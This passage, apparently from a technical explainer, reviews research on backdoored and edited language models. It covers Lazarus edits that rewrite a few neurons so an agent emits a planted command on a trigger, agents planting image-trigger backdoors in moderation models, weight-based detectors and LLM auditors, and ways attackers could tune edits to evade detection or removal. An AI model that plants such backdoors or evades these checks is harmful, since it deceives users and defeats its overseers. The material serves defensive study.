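One clue is the rank of the difference. Any matrix has a set of singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL could differ from the original in up to 1,600 directions, but a single ROME edit leaves only one nonzero singular value. A BadEdit update built from 15 keys leaves at most 15 in each layer it changes. (Rounding the weights when saving them adds faint differences in every direction, so in practice an inspector looks for a few singular values much larger than the rest.)

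Low rank isn't evidence of malice, though, because LoRA fine-tuning produces low-rank changes by design. By this measure, a rank-16 LoRA update looks much like a small batch of edits, but a MEMIT batch of 10,000 facts can produce a full-rank change. The test may therefore flag a benign fine-tune and miss a very large set of edits.

A second check looks for rows of a matrix that moved much further than the others. Tanveer flags any row more than three standard deviations from the average, and one row in the edited Phi-2 scored 226. The number sounds more alarming than it is. Suppose that one row out of n moved by a distance d and the rest didn't move at all. The mean movement is then d/n and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n, so the changed row scores

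z = (d − d/n) / (d√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1).

If only one row changes, the distance it moves cancels out of the score. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, which matches the reported score to two decimal places. The score therefore shows that only one row changed, but not how far it moved or why.

That also explains why failed edits looked just as suspicious. Two other models in the study scored about 105 and 92, although neither produced the planted text when tested. The weight checks also flagged a harmless adaptation that Tanveer used as a control.

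When a publisher says it has fine-tuned a model, it is more useful to check whether the weights changed more than the stated training would explain. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. They took the largest value across all of each model's matrices.

| Model | Harmless fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
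|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned agents moved further than the harmless ones in both cases. But the harmless 8-billion-weight agent moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-weight one, so no single threshold would work for both. The inspector needs a harmless model trained from the same base by the same recipe. A hub could train one, if the publisher described the recipe truthfully. Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test how much a false description would matter.

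This audit suits a backdoor planted by training, which spreads changes over many weights, but it would probably miss a concentrated edit. If only seven of 12,000 rows change, the distributions can differ by at most 7/12,000, or about 0.0006, a fifth of the gap that harmless training produced in the smaller model. The row check would flag those seven rows. An inspector with a base model therefore needs both kinds of test.

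### What a Lazarus edit leaves in the weights

Edits of about that size are enough to take over an agent. The Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons. The researchers also tried to detect the edit without a base model.

A neuron in most current feed-forward layers has three vectors of weights. Two of them, the gate vector g and the up vector u, read the incoming hidden state h and together determine how active the neuron is:

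a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h).

The function silu maps large negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its third vector, d, by a(h) and adds the result to the hidden state.

Lazarus rewrites neurons in the last layer that normally contribute almost nothing, so losing their original function does little harm. Each rewritten neuron stays nearly inactive on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's text, so a seven-token text needs about seven neurons. In most of the tests, the planted text was a command that printed a harmless marker.

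A backdoor using seven neurons, fitted on 23 examples, made Nemotron-Terminal-8B produce the whole command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. With six neurons, the success rate for one kind of trigger was 51.0% after fitting on 23 examples and 83.7% after fitting on 2,393. The researchers measured these rates on recorded conversations with teacher forcing, the lenient kind of test that Yang and colleagues criticised. Nemotron did about as well when it wrote freely, but for one of the two kinds of trigger it also produced the command in 0.14% of cases where the trigger was absent.

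The edit is detectable because each neuron has to overpower the rest of the network at the right moment. The size of silu(z) never exceeds that of z, so the neuron's contribution can't be longer than

‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ × ‖h‖².

A strong push therefore requires either a large product of the three lengths or a large hidden state. An inspector can compute this product for every neuron without running the model or knowing the trigger.

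Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five measurements of the last layer. Two came from asking a language model how to recognise the edits. The first is whether any neuron has an unusually large or small product of lengths, and the second is whether any neuron's three lengths all rank near the top or bottom of the layer. The other three come from the design of the attack and are taken on the neuron with the longest d. They are how unusual that length is, whether g and u point the same way, and whether d points towards a particular token in the vocabulary.

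The researchers trained and tested the detector on 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, keeping 35 edited and 31 unedited models for the test. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Measurements used | Edited models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Product of lengths | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| Rank of lengths | 85.7 | 32.3 |
| Both of these | 91.4 | 32.3 |
| Length of d | 71.4 | 16.1 |
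| Agreement of g and u | 77.1 | 12.9 |
| Agreement of d with a token | 77.1 | 9.7 |
| These last three together | 80.0 | 9.7 |
| All five | 91.4 | 9.7 |

The full detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

The 91.4% figure for edited models is also less reliable than it looks because the detector was trained on close relatives of every edited model in the test. All 114 edited models came from three base models and two kinds of trigger, and most were the same edit refitted with slightly different settings. The researchers divided these models at random between training and testing, so the figure measures how well the detector recognises further examples of a known attack. The test set also left out some variants from the same study, including an edit to 60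 neurons and edits fitted without the formula that makes g and u equal. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only one family of edits.

### When most models are clean

The detector's usefulness also depends on how many models in the wild are edited. Nobody knows the true figure, but suppose it is one in 1,000 and a hub scans 100,000 models. Of these, 100 are edited and 99,900 are clean. At the reported rates, the detector flags about 91 of the edited models and 9,690 of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is really edited is

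91 / (91 + 9,690) = 0.9%.

The detector catches nine out of ten edits, but more than 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.09%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.09% would take a far larger test, with roughly 3,300 clean models, even if the detector made no mistakes.

A pass is more informative. Among models the detector didn't flag, about one in 10,500 would be edited, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. This estimate holds only if the edits resemble Lazarus. An ordinary ROME edit changes a layer in the middle of the network, and this detector doesn't scan those layers.

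A flag is more likely to be correct when a company is checking one model it has reason to suspect. If the company thinks there is an even chance of tampering, a flag raises the probability to about 90%. The same detector could therefore be worth using in an investigation but useless for automatically banning uploads.

Tanveer got false alarms from a different scanner, which examines the model's activity, tests its output and can work without a base model. It grades each model as clean, suspicious or backdoored. Of five models with planted behaviour, it graded four as backdoored and one as suspicious, but it also graded all 17 clean models as suspicious, so the suspicious grade was not useful in this test. If only the backdoored grade counts as a detection, the scanner detected four of the five and raised no false alarms. However, Tanveer had refined the grading rules on models from the same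 development set, so these rates may not hold for other models.

### Audits by language models

A fixed detector looks for patterns that somebody has already described. A language model could in principle notice new ones. Three studies from November 2026 tested this by having a model inspect another network's weights, rather than rewrite them as in weight-space programming. The auditors had to find different things, which explains why the studies' results seem to contradict one another.

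Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one complete model at a time, without the base model or any hint about the edit. These two auditors could write code, examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours before calling it tampered or clean, or giving no verdict. The table shows the results as percentages for the 114 edited and 103 clean models.

| Auditor | Models | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
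|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | edited | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | clean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | clean | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

Astra never classified a model as clean. It either reported tampering or gave no verdict, so an honest publisher could hardly ever have had a model cleared. Opus 5.5 gave a verdict more often and wrongly classified 47 of the edited models as clean.

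Both raised far fewer false alarms than the five-measurement detector. If one model in 1,000 is edited, about 7% of Astra's reports of tampering would be correct, which is still low but more than seven times the detector's figure. Running Astra only on models already flagged by the detector would raise the share to about 40% if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because the same naturally odd neurons may trigger false alarms in both. The estimate also rests on a single false alarm among 103 clean models, so one more would have changed it a lot.

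In an earlier trial in the same study, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered the planted marker, but its instructions had given the location of one of those neurons as an example. The researchers disclose the hint and don't count the trial as unaided discovery. In a second session, with an unedited model, the auditor mistook a normal feature of the network for tampering.

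In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents plant backdoors in vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Some of the models decide whether a picture is safe to publish, and others read text from documents. The trigger was a pattern added to the image, too faint for a person to notice. It made the moderation models pass 93% to 100% of the pictures they would otherwise have rejected, while their accuracy on normal pictures changed by at most two percentage points.

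A language-model agent then audited the weights. It could not run the models, see any pictures or consult the originals. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. In the backdoored models it found unusually large changes in a few layers, signals routed through parts of the network that are normally idle, and output weights that pointed towards words such as "Safe".

The perfect score is based on few models. The paper describes seven successful edits, and an auditor that missed a third of such edits would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Dabholkar and colleagues report no false alarms but don't say how many clean models they tested, so readers can't estimate the false-alarm rate. These edits may also have been easier to find than Lazarus edits. Each had to carry a signal from the image through much of the network to the output, which left traces in several places,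 whereas Lazarus alters a handful of neurons in one layer.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute set a much harder task in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Their auditors received the weights as plain text and could not run any code, so they couldn't calculate the lengths of every neuron's vectors or sort them. They had to choose between two models or two adapters (small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves).

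In one test, auditors received two 190-million-parameter language models and had to identify which one researchers had poisoned to write gibberish after a keyword. One auditor, Astra, was right in all ten runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in seven of ten when the researchers added it in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time.

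In another test, one adapter gave the model a harmless personality, such as a gloomy robot, and the other made it always lie or run scams. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, although the cases aren't fully independent because they all used the same four adapters. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, picked it in 14.

Those malicious adapters had no trigger and misbehaved all the time. When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. It never identified the trigger keyword or the hidden behaviour.

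These results differ from those of the other two studies partly because of the lack of tools and partly because the question was different. Zeng, Dabholkar and their colleagues tested whether somebody had altered a model by hand, which leaves isolated, unusually large weights. In the adapter tests, both adapters came from training, so both contained ordinary-looking changes, and the auditor had to work out which adapter was malicious. No current method does that reliably from the weights alone. A hub faces the same problem when a publisher hides a backdoor in an honest-looking fine-tune.

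### Searching for the trigger

An inspector who finds the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor, which is much stronger evidence than an unusual neuron. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to find triggers without prior information about them or the planted behaviour. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce training text, looks for fragments that might contain a trigger, and tests whether those fragments cause unusual patterns of attention and output.

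The first step probably wouldn't work on an edit made without training. In its simplest form, Lazarus calculates the new weights directly, so the model never trains on a poisoned document that it could later repeat. Even the refined version, which adjusts the chosen neurons over a few hundred training steps, teaches the model only to produce the planted command after the trigger, not to produce the trigger itself. The neurons learn to recognise the trigger, but that doesn't mean the model can be made to write it. GPT-6 Astra used no examples when it wrote backdoors into small networks from a plain-language instruction.

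The scanner's second step could still be useful, because a working backdoor has to change the model's output when its trigger appears, regardless of how the attacker planted it. But the inspector would need another source of candidate triggers. Tanveer's scanner tries rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can find triggers made of those tokens. It is unlikely to find an ordinary phrase several words long, and it cannot find a faint pattern in an image.

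The planted output is often easier to find than the trigger. In the Lazarus edits, each neuron's output vector points towards a token of the command, and in the vision-language models, altered weights pointed towards "Safe". In the Turing Institute's poisoned models, the traces that Astra took for the trigger probably came from the planted gibberish. This makes sense because an edit in a late layer has to specify its output in the model's vocabulary. The trigger appears only as a direction in a hidden state that already mixes many earlier words, and that direction is much harder to translate back into text.

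An inspector could therefore look first for neurons that strongly promote suspicious output, such as a download command, without knowing the trigger. This wouldn't expose a planted fact, because promoting the word "Paris" isn't suspicious. For planted facts, the more promising approach is to work out the edited subject from the difference between the edited model's weights and the base model's, which requires access to the base model.

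### Attackers who know the detector

None of the error rates above comes from a test in which the attacker knew about the detector and tried to avoid it. They may be too low, because attackers can also run published detectors.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues gave some agents a second round of training that penalised malicious calls made without the trigger. They wanted to make the backdoor more precise, but the training also weakened the high-temperature test. In the smaller model, the share of stray calls at a temperature of 2.0 fell from 2.96% to 2.06%. An attacker who set out to defeat the test might weaken it further.

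The large product of lengths in a Lazarus neuron is harder for an attacker to avoid than the agreement between g and u. The agreement comes from one convenient way of building the neuron, and the attack also worked on two of the three base models when the researchers started from the neurons' original weights. Zeng and colleagues prove that if an edit uses exactly one neuron per planted token, and its pushes are strong and distinct enough, every edited neuron must have a product above a certain size. If an attacker spreads the edit over more neurons, the guaranteed minimum for the largest product falls in proportion to their number, though the actual products may not fall with it.

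The related measurement in the detector was the least reliable on clean models, flagging 45% of them when used alone. The signs that kept false alarms low were specific to this design.

An agent's commands can also be checked for signs of a backdoor, however it was planted, because a malicious command has to appear before it can do harm. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every command and a language model reviews those the classifier rates as dangerous. It caught every malicious call in their data and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious calls were the same command in different conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would catch an unfamiliar or disguised one. The monitor also can't catch a planted falsehood, which reaches the user as an ordinary sentence rather than a command.

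## Can an unwanted edit be undone?

Anyone who has the base model can easily undo an unwanted edit. A ROME edit changes one matrix, so copying the original matrix back restores the model exactly. An owner who kept a record of the edit can remove it without the base model by subtracting the rank-one update, which leaves only rounding errors. Any later edits stay in place, though their outputs shift slightly where their keys overlap with the removed edit's key.

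Even a crude repair works if the base model is available. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) ranked the weights in an edited matrix by how much the edit had changed them, then set the top 30% to zero. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B then preferred the old answer to the new one in over 90% of cases.

But copying back the base weights also discards any legitimate later training, such as fine-tuning that made the model better at summarising news. Some users have no trusted copy to restore. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove an edit using only the edited model, ideally without knowing what the edit was.

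An in-context edit puts a false statement in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the defender only has to change the input. *How to Make LLMs Forget*, a 2024 paper by Youssef and others, does this with prompt tuning, which adds a few tokens to the prompt and learns their vectors by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. The aim is for the model to answer as it would without the false statement. Like the edit, the tokens affect only prompts that contain them. Edited weights are harder to reverse because the prompt contains no false statement.

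### Reading the new answer from the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested whether a defender could identify a planted answer from the altered matrix alone, without having the original matrix or knowing the edited subject or relation.

Their method, EditScope, replaces the usual question with five meaningless tokens that never change. The researchers inserted edited matrices into a model one at a time and trained the other weights in the same layer so that the model responded to these tokens with the answer planted in each matrix. If an edit placed the Space Needle in Paris, the correct response was "Paris". They trained on 600 matrices, each with a single edit, and tested the model on matrices it had not seen.

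For ROME edits, the model produced the planted answer 99.4% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 97.6% on GPT-J, 96.5% on Llama-3-8B and 91.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy stayed between 87% and 100% for edits to kinds of relation absent from the training examples. Youssef and colleagues think this works because an edit makes the planted answer far more probable than an ordinary fact.

EditScope recovers an edit's new answer ("Paris") but not its subject ("Space Needle"). A separate classifier can predict the relation, which narrows the search for the subject. A bigger obstacle is that each training example was the clean matrix plus one edit, so making the examples required the base model, which the defender is assumed to lack. A defender could add edits to the suspect model instead, but every example would then also contain the unknown edit. The method may be more useful to a hub or publisher that has the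 base model, can see that a matrix has changed, and wants to know what the change makes the model output.

### Removing the largest components

Removing an edit turns out to require less information than reading it. Youssef and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components in order of size:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

One way to try to undo an edit is to drop the k largest components and keep the rest, because an edit strong enough to override a fact should be among the largest. This needs no training and no base model.

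Suppose the original matrix has components of size 5, 4 and 3, and an edit adds one of size 20 at right angles to the others. Dropping the largest component removes the edit and leaves the original matrix intact. If the edit's component has size 4.5 instead, it is the second largest. Dropping only the largest component then removes the original component of size 5 and leaves the edit, while dropping the two largest removes both.

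GPT-2 XL is close to the first case. The directions in its largest component had a similarity of 0.98 to those in the ROME update, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.77 for GPT-J and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, where the edit was spread over several components. The table shows results in per cent for 310 ROME edits per model, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

| Model | Original answer returns, k = 1 | Original answer returns, k = 15 | New answer remains, k = 15 |
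|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

The best result was 94.5%, on GPT-2 XL with 11 components removed. A defender couldn't find the best number to remove this way, because it requires checking against the original answers, which a defender wouldn't have. But after about ten components, the exact number makes little difference on these models.

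Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. GPT-2 XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, and an edit moved it to Venezuela. After the reversal, the model placed it in Mexico. A defender without the base model could see that the answer had changed but not that it still differed from the original. The scores compare only the first token of each answer, so they can be too lenient or too strict, as when "footballer" counts as a failure because the original answer was "soccer player".

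Repairing Llama-3-8B by removing 15 components did little visible damage, and the model scored about as well on six standard language tests as it had with the edit in place. Youssef and colleagues report that the approach also works on edits made with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the learned editor MEND, and on models with many edits.

### One mask for many edits

Deleting part of a matrix can't add a fact to a model, such as where a highway is. If the original answer comes back after the deletion, the information must have still been in the model after the edit. Holmov and colleagues studied how an edit keeps that information from reaching the output.

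The researchers used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights where the mask has a one and sets the others to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits to different facts, each with its own edited matrix. The training aimed to make the old answer more probable than the new one, remove no more than about 10% of the weights, and keep the outputs close to those of the unedited model. For MEMIT, they trained a mask for one layer of a model with 1,000 edits and tested it on another set of 1,000.

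This training requires the base model and, for ROME, about 40 hours on a graphics card. Users can then apply the mask to other edited copies of the same model without knowing which facts have changed. The table shows the results in per cent. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one, and the last column shows how often the model's most probable token matched the original model's.

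| Method and model | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed | Same first choice, test edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

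The abstract's claim that the mask reverses over 70% of test edits therefore slightly overstates the result for Qwen. The test edits also involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training edits. When tested on ten new kinds, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 59% of those to Llama.

Masking sometimes also repaired damage to general text prediction. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. On Llama, however, MEMIT edits raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further, to 12.5.

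### Suppressed or overwritten

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. Their best evidence is the mask, a fixed list of weights to delete. Suppose an edit makes a model output that Marie Curie discovered krypton, and the mask brings back "radium". The same mask works on edits about many other subjects, and it can't contain the right answers to all of them, so "radium" must come from weights that the edit left in the model.

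The researchers measured how much each layer's attention and feed-forward parts added to an answer's score to see how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, compared with 0.13 for the original answer in the unedited model. Attention in later layers then amplified this unusually strong signal, an effect the researchers call overattention. The later feed-forward parts behaved much as they had before. In Llama, the attention surge occurred mainly in layers 19 to 21. The mask greatly reduced the surge in GPT-2 XL and removed it in Llama.

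This is good evidence that the old fact survives, but weaker evidence that overattention hides it. The mask cuts off the signal at its source, so the later surge in attention would shrink whether it caused the edit to succeed or was only a consequence. A better test would block the surge while leaving the edited matrix unchanged.

The results also don't show that the old fact survives in the edited matrix. If several layers store the same fact, as Hase and colleagues had suggested, weakening the edited layer might let the other layers determine the answer again.

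Only 18% of the weights the mask removed were among those that ROME had changed most, so the mask does not work by deleting the largest changes. The removed weights were concentrated in certain output dimensions, including one in GPT-2 XL that lost about 75% of its weights. This fits the view that different edits depend on some of the same pathways, even though each edit changes the weights differently.

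Holmov and colleagues say suppression also explains why edits don't carry over to related facts. It probably explains part of the problem. But in Cohen and colleagues' tests, the original answers did not account for most of the failures, though they would have if the old facts had simply resurfaced in related questions.

### Using the mask to block edits

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across kinds of relation. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for editing and suggest using the mask to lock a model against edits.

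"Necessary" is too strong, since 38% of edits still worked. The researchers also compared the mask only with ordinary editing, not with a random mask of the same size, so some of the drop could come from disabling a tenth of the layer. A more basic problem with using the mask to block edits is that an attacker with write access can remove it or edit a different layer.

### Removing some edits and keeping others

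Dropping the largest components removes good edits along with bad ones. An owner who has corrected 99 outdated facts won't want to lose all those corrections to remove one planted falsehood. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove chosen edits while preserving the rest.

Their defender has only the edited model but knows which facts to reverse, for example the location of the Space Needle. The method has four steps:

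1. Decompose the edited matrix and set aside its largest components, 256 for GPT-2 XL and 512 for the larger models.
2. Delete all of these components from a copy of the model. The copy's answers to questions about the chosen facts serve as an estimate of the original answers.
3. Give every number in the vectors u and v of the large components a gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1. Train the gates until the model's answers to those questions resemble the copy's, with a penalty for changing hidden states at tokens other than the last token of the subject.
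4. Rescale each vector to its earlier length and put the matrix back together.

A component can contain information about many facts, and the gates let the method weaken part of the component. For example, gates of 1 and 0.5 change the vector (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4), which is then rescaled to about (0.83, 0.55). Without rescaling, the method removed the chosen edits about as well but lost more of the other edits.

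In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to a model and removed 50 of them at once. They tested the removed edits with reworded questions and counted how often the first token of the answer matched the original model's. For the other 50, they counted how often it still matched the edited model's. The table shows the percentages for Llama-3-8B after ROME edits from CounterFact. Re-editing means using AlphaEdit to write the copy's estimated answers back into the model.

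| Treatment | Removed facts: matches original model | Other edits: matches edited model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 100 |
| Delete all 512 components | 79 | 31 |
| Gated shrinkage | 76 | 84 |
| Re-editing | 76 | 91 |

The untreated model already matched the original for 28% of the facts because the edits didn't always carry over to reworded questions. Gated shrinkage restored the original answers nearly as well as deleting everything, and it kept far more of the other edits. Plain re-editing kept even more, both here and on the other models and editing methods with CounterFact results, but gated shrinkage usually did better on the zsRE questions. A defender could reasonably try re-editing first, especially to remove a single fact, since it kept nearly all the other edits in that case.

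Both treatments rely on the copy's estimate of the original answers, so neither can be expected to restore an answer that the copy gets wrong. They also rely on someone having correctly identified the bad edits. Jiang and colleagues assume a detector has already done this and don't test what happens when it makes mistakes.

A harder test used the exact prompts that had planted the facts, whereas the training in step 3 uses only rewordings. On these prompts, gated shrinkage restored the first token of the original answer in 59% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 49% on Mistral-7B and 46% on Llama-3-8B, up from between 0% and 5% before treatment. The remaining answers weren't necessarily the planted ones, because the score counts any different first token as a failure. Even so, a defender who tests only rewordings could believe that an edit has gone when the attacker's own wording still triggers it.

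### More edits, more overlap

Selective removal gets harder as edits accumulate, because more of them share the same components. Jiang and colleagues repeated the CounterFact experiment with 1,000 edits, again removing 50. They left out ROME, which performs poorly with so many edits, but included SimIE, a method that adjusts successive ROME edits to behave more like a batch. In the table, the first number is the percentage of removed facts for which the answer matched the original model's, and the second is the percentage of other edits that remained.

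| Model and editing method | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, SimIE | 98 / 73 | 92 / 36 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 82 / 84 | 79 / 61 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 84 / 84 | 80 / 76 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimIE | 74 / 80 | 81 / 63 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 59 / 55 | 30 / 28 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 50 / 57 | 55 / 44 |

In most rows, the method removed the chosen edits about as well as before but kept fewer of the others. The exception was MEMIT on Llama, where both figures fell by about half. Those 1,000 edits had moved the model so far from its original state that even re-editing restored none of the 50 facts. Each figure comes from only two runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

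Removing more edits at once leaves fewer of the others intact. After 100 SimIE edits to Llama, 93% of the other facts stayed in place when one was removed, compared with 80% when fifty were removed together. Edits spread over several layers were harder to reverse than edits to a single layer, probably because the method treats each layer separately and can't fully account for their combined effect.

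### Backdoors, later training and prepared attackers

These success rates are all for false or updated facts, which are easier to reverse than backdoors. Selective reversal needs a question that produces the unwanted answer, so using it on a backdoor requires knowing the trigger. Dropping a matrix's largest components doesn't require the trigger, but a defender without it can't check whether the repair worked. This method might work on Lazarus, whose rewritten neurons need unusually long vectors that could stand out among the components. However, the results on facts don't show that it would, and a BadEdit update can have many more components to remove than a single ROME edit.

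Later fine-tuning would make an edit harder to undo, even if the edit survived. The matrix would contain both the edit and the new training, so deleting large components could remove some of each. The right answer to restore would also be less clear, since the fine-tuned model might correctly answer differently from the base model. EditScope and the shared mask were trained on matrices taken straight after editing, so they may be less accurate on matrices that have changed since.

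Research on reversing edits only partly covers learned editors. Youssef and colleagues include MEND, but Holmov and colleagues leave such editors to future work, and Jiang and colleagues tested only locate-and-edit methods. Edits might be harder to reverse if the editor doesn't concentrate its changes in a few large components.

The edits in these experiments also came from standard methods and were not designed to resist removal. An attacker can test edits against a published reversal method before releasing a model and keep only one that survives. On Qwen2.5-7B, about a quarter of ordinary ROME edits survived the removal of 15 components, so an attacker choosing among similar edits would need about four attempts on average to find one that survives.

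## Can information removed by an edit be recovered?

Deleting a fact is harder than correcting it. A correction succeeds if the model gives the new answer to ordinary questions, even if the old answer survives somewhere in the network. To delete a fact, the model's owner has to block every way of recovering the old answer, including from the hidden states if the weights are public.

Low leak rates therefore offer less protection than they seem to. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true probability would be lower, but blocking 98% of attempts still doesn't delete the information. Holmov and colleagues also found that edits tend to suppress old facts rather than overwrite them, which gives an adversary good reason to keep trying.

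### A budget of guesses

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) sets out an early test of whether editing deletes information. An adversary who knows the question tries to recover the deleted answer by producing a list of B candidates. The attack succeeds if the answer is anywhere on the list, and the attack success rate is the share of deleted facts recovered this way.

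They give three reasons for allowing more than one guess. A thief may be able to check each candidate, as when trying passwords. A harasser can write to ten possible email addresses without knowing which is right. And a person who has asked a company to delete their work address is unlikely to be satisfied if the model still reliably produces it among 20 others.

Two of the attacks require the model's weights and use the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from the middle of the network by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores. This roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. An edited model may rank "Spain" highly in the middle layers but no longer do so by the final layer.

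The first attack collects the most probable tokens at several layers. On GPT-J, with 20 guesses allowed, taking four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21 worked best. The second attack looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply from one layer to the next, because the probability of a suppressed answer has to rise before it falls. The third attack does not require access to the model's weights. A paraphrasing model rewords the question four times, and the attacker samples five answers to each version.

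Patil and colleagues deleted facts from GPT-J one at a time by using ROME to change the answer to the word "dummy". They used 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J had known before the edits and that had one-token answers. With 20 guesses, the best hidden-state attack recovered 38% of the facts and the rewording attack recovered 29%. A single guess from the hidden states recovered 18%. When MEMIT was used to delete answers to zsRE questions, the hidden-state attack recovered 89% of them, perhaps because MEMIT's edits were weaker than ROME's.

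Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. If the question asks for someone's mother tongue, a list of 20 common languages will often include the right one, even if the model no longer stores the fact. The results tables don't include a comparison with such a list. The 18% success rate for a single guess is harder to explain by luck. The facts were also public and had short answers, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could recover a phone number, which is many tokens long and can't be guessed from its category.

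### Defences against extraction

Patil and colleagues then changed the goal of the edit. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact facts that each attack recovered from GPT-J with 20 guesses after ROME edits.

| Aim of the edit | Probable tokens in hidden states | Changes between layers | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Give a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
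| Make the true answer improbable | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| Also keep it off the list of top tokens in chosen layers | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Make chosen layers as uncertain as possible | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| Make it improbable for reworded questions too | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |

Ordinary CounterFact edits, which substitute a false answer for the true one, left the true answer on the attacker's list almost every time, possibly because the two answers are of the same kind. An edit that makes the model output "English" may also make other languages more likely, including the correct one. On zsRE, the first attack recovered only 21% of answers after this type of edit, so the result depends heavily on the data.

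The most successful defence maximises the entropy of the predictions in the chosen layers, so that no token stands out. It nearly stopped both hidden-state attacks, although Patil and colleagues had designed it only against the first. It had no effect on the rewording attack, and it was less reliable on GPT-2 XL, where it held the first hidden-state attack to 6% but the second still recovered 41%.

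Adding reworded questions to the edit stopped the rewording attack only when the attacker used exactly the same rewordings. A more aggressive edit lowered the attack's success rate, but it also cut the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

Llama-2-7B was harder to protect. Rewording the question recovered more than half of the deleted answers under every defence, including the two that kept the success rate of both hidden-state attacks below 5%. Patil and colleagues concluded that no single defence protects against all possible attacks, though they consider deletion a tractable problem.

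### Context that brings the old answer back

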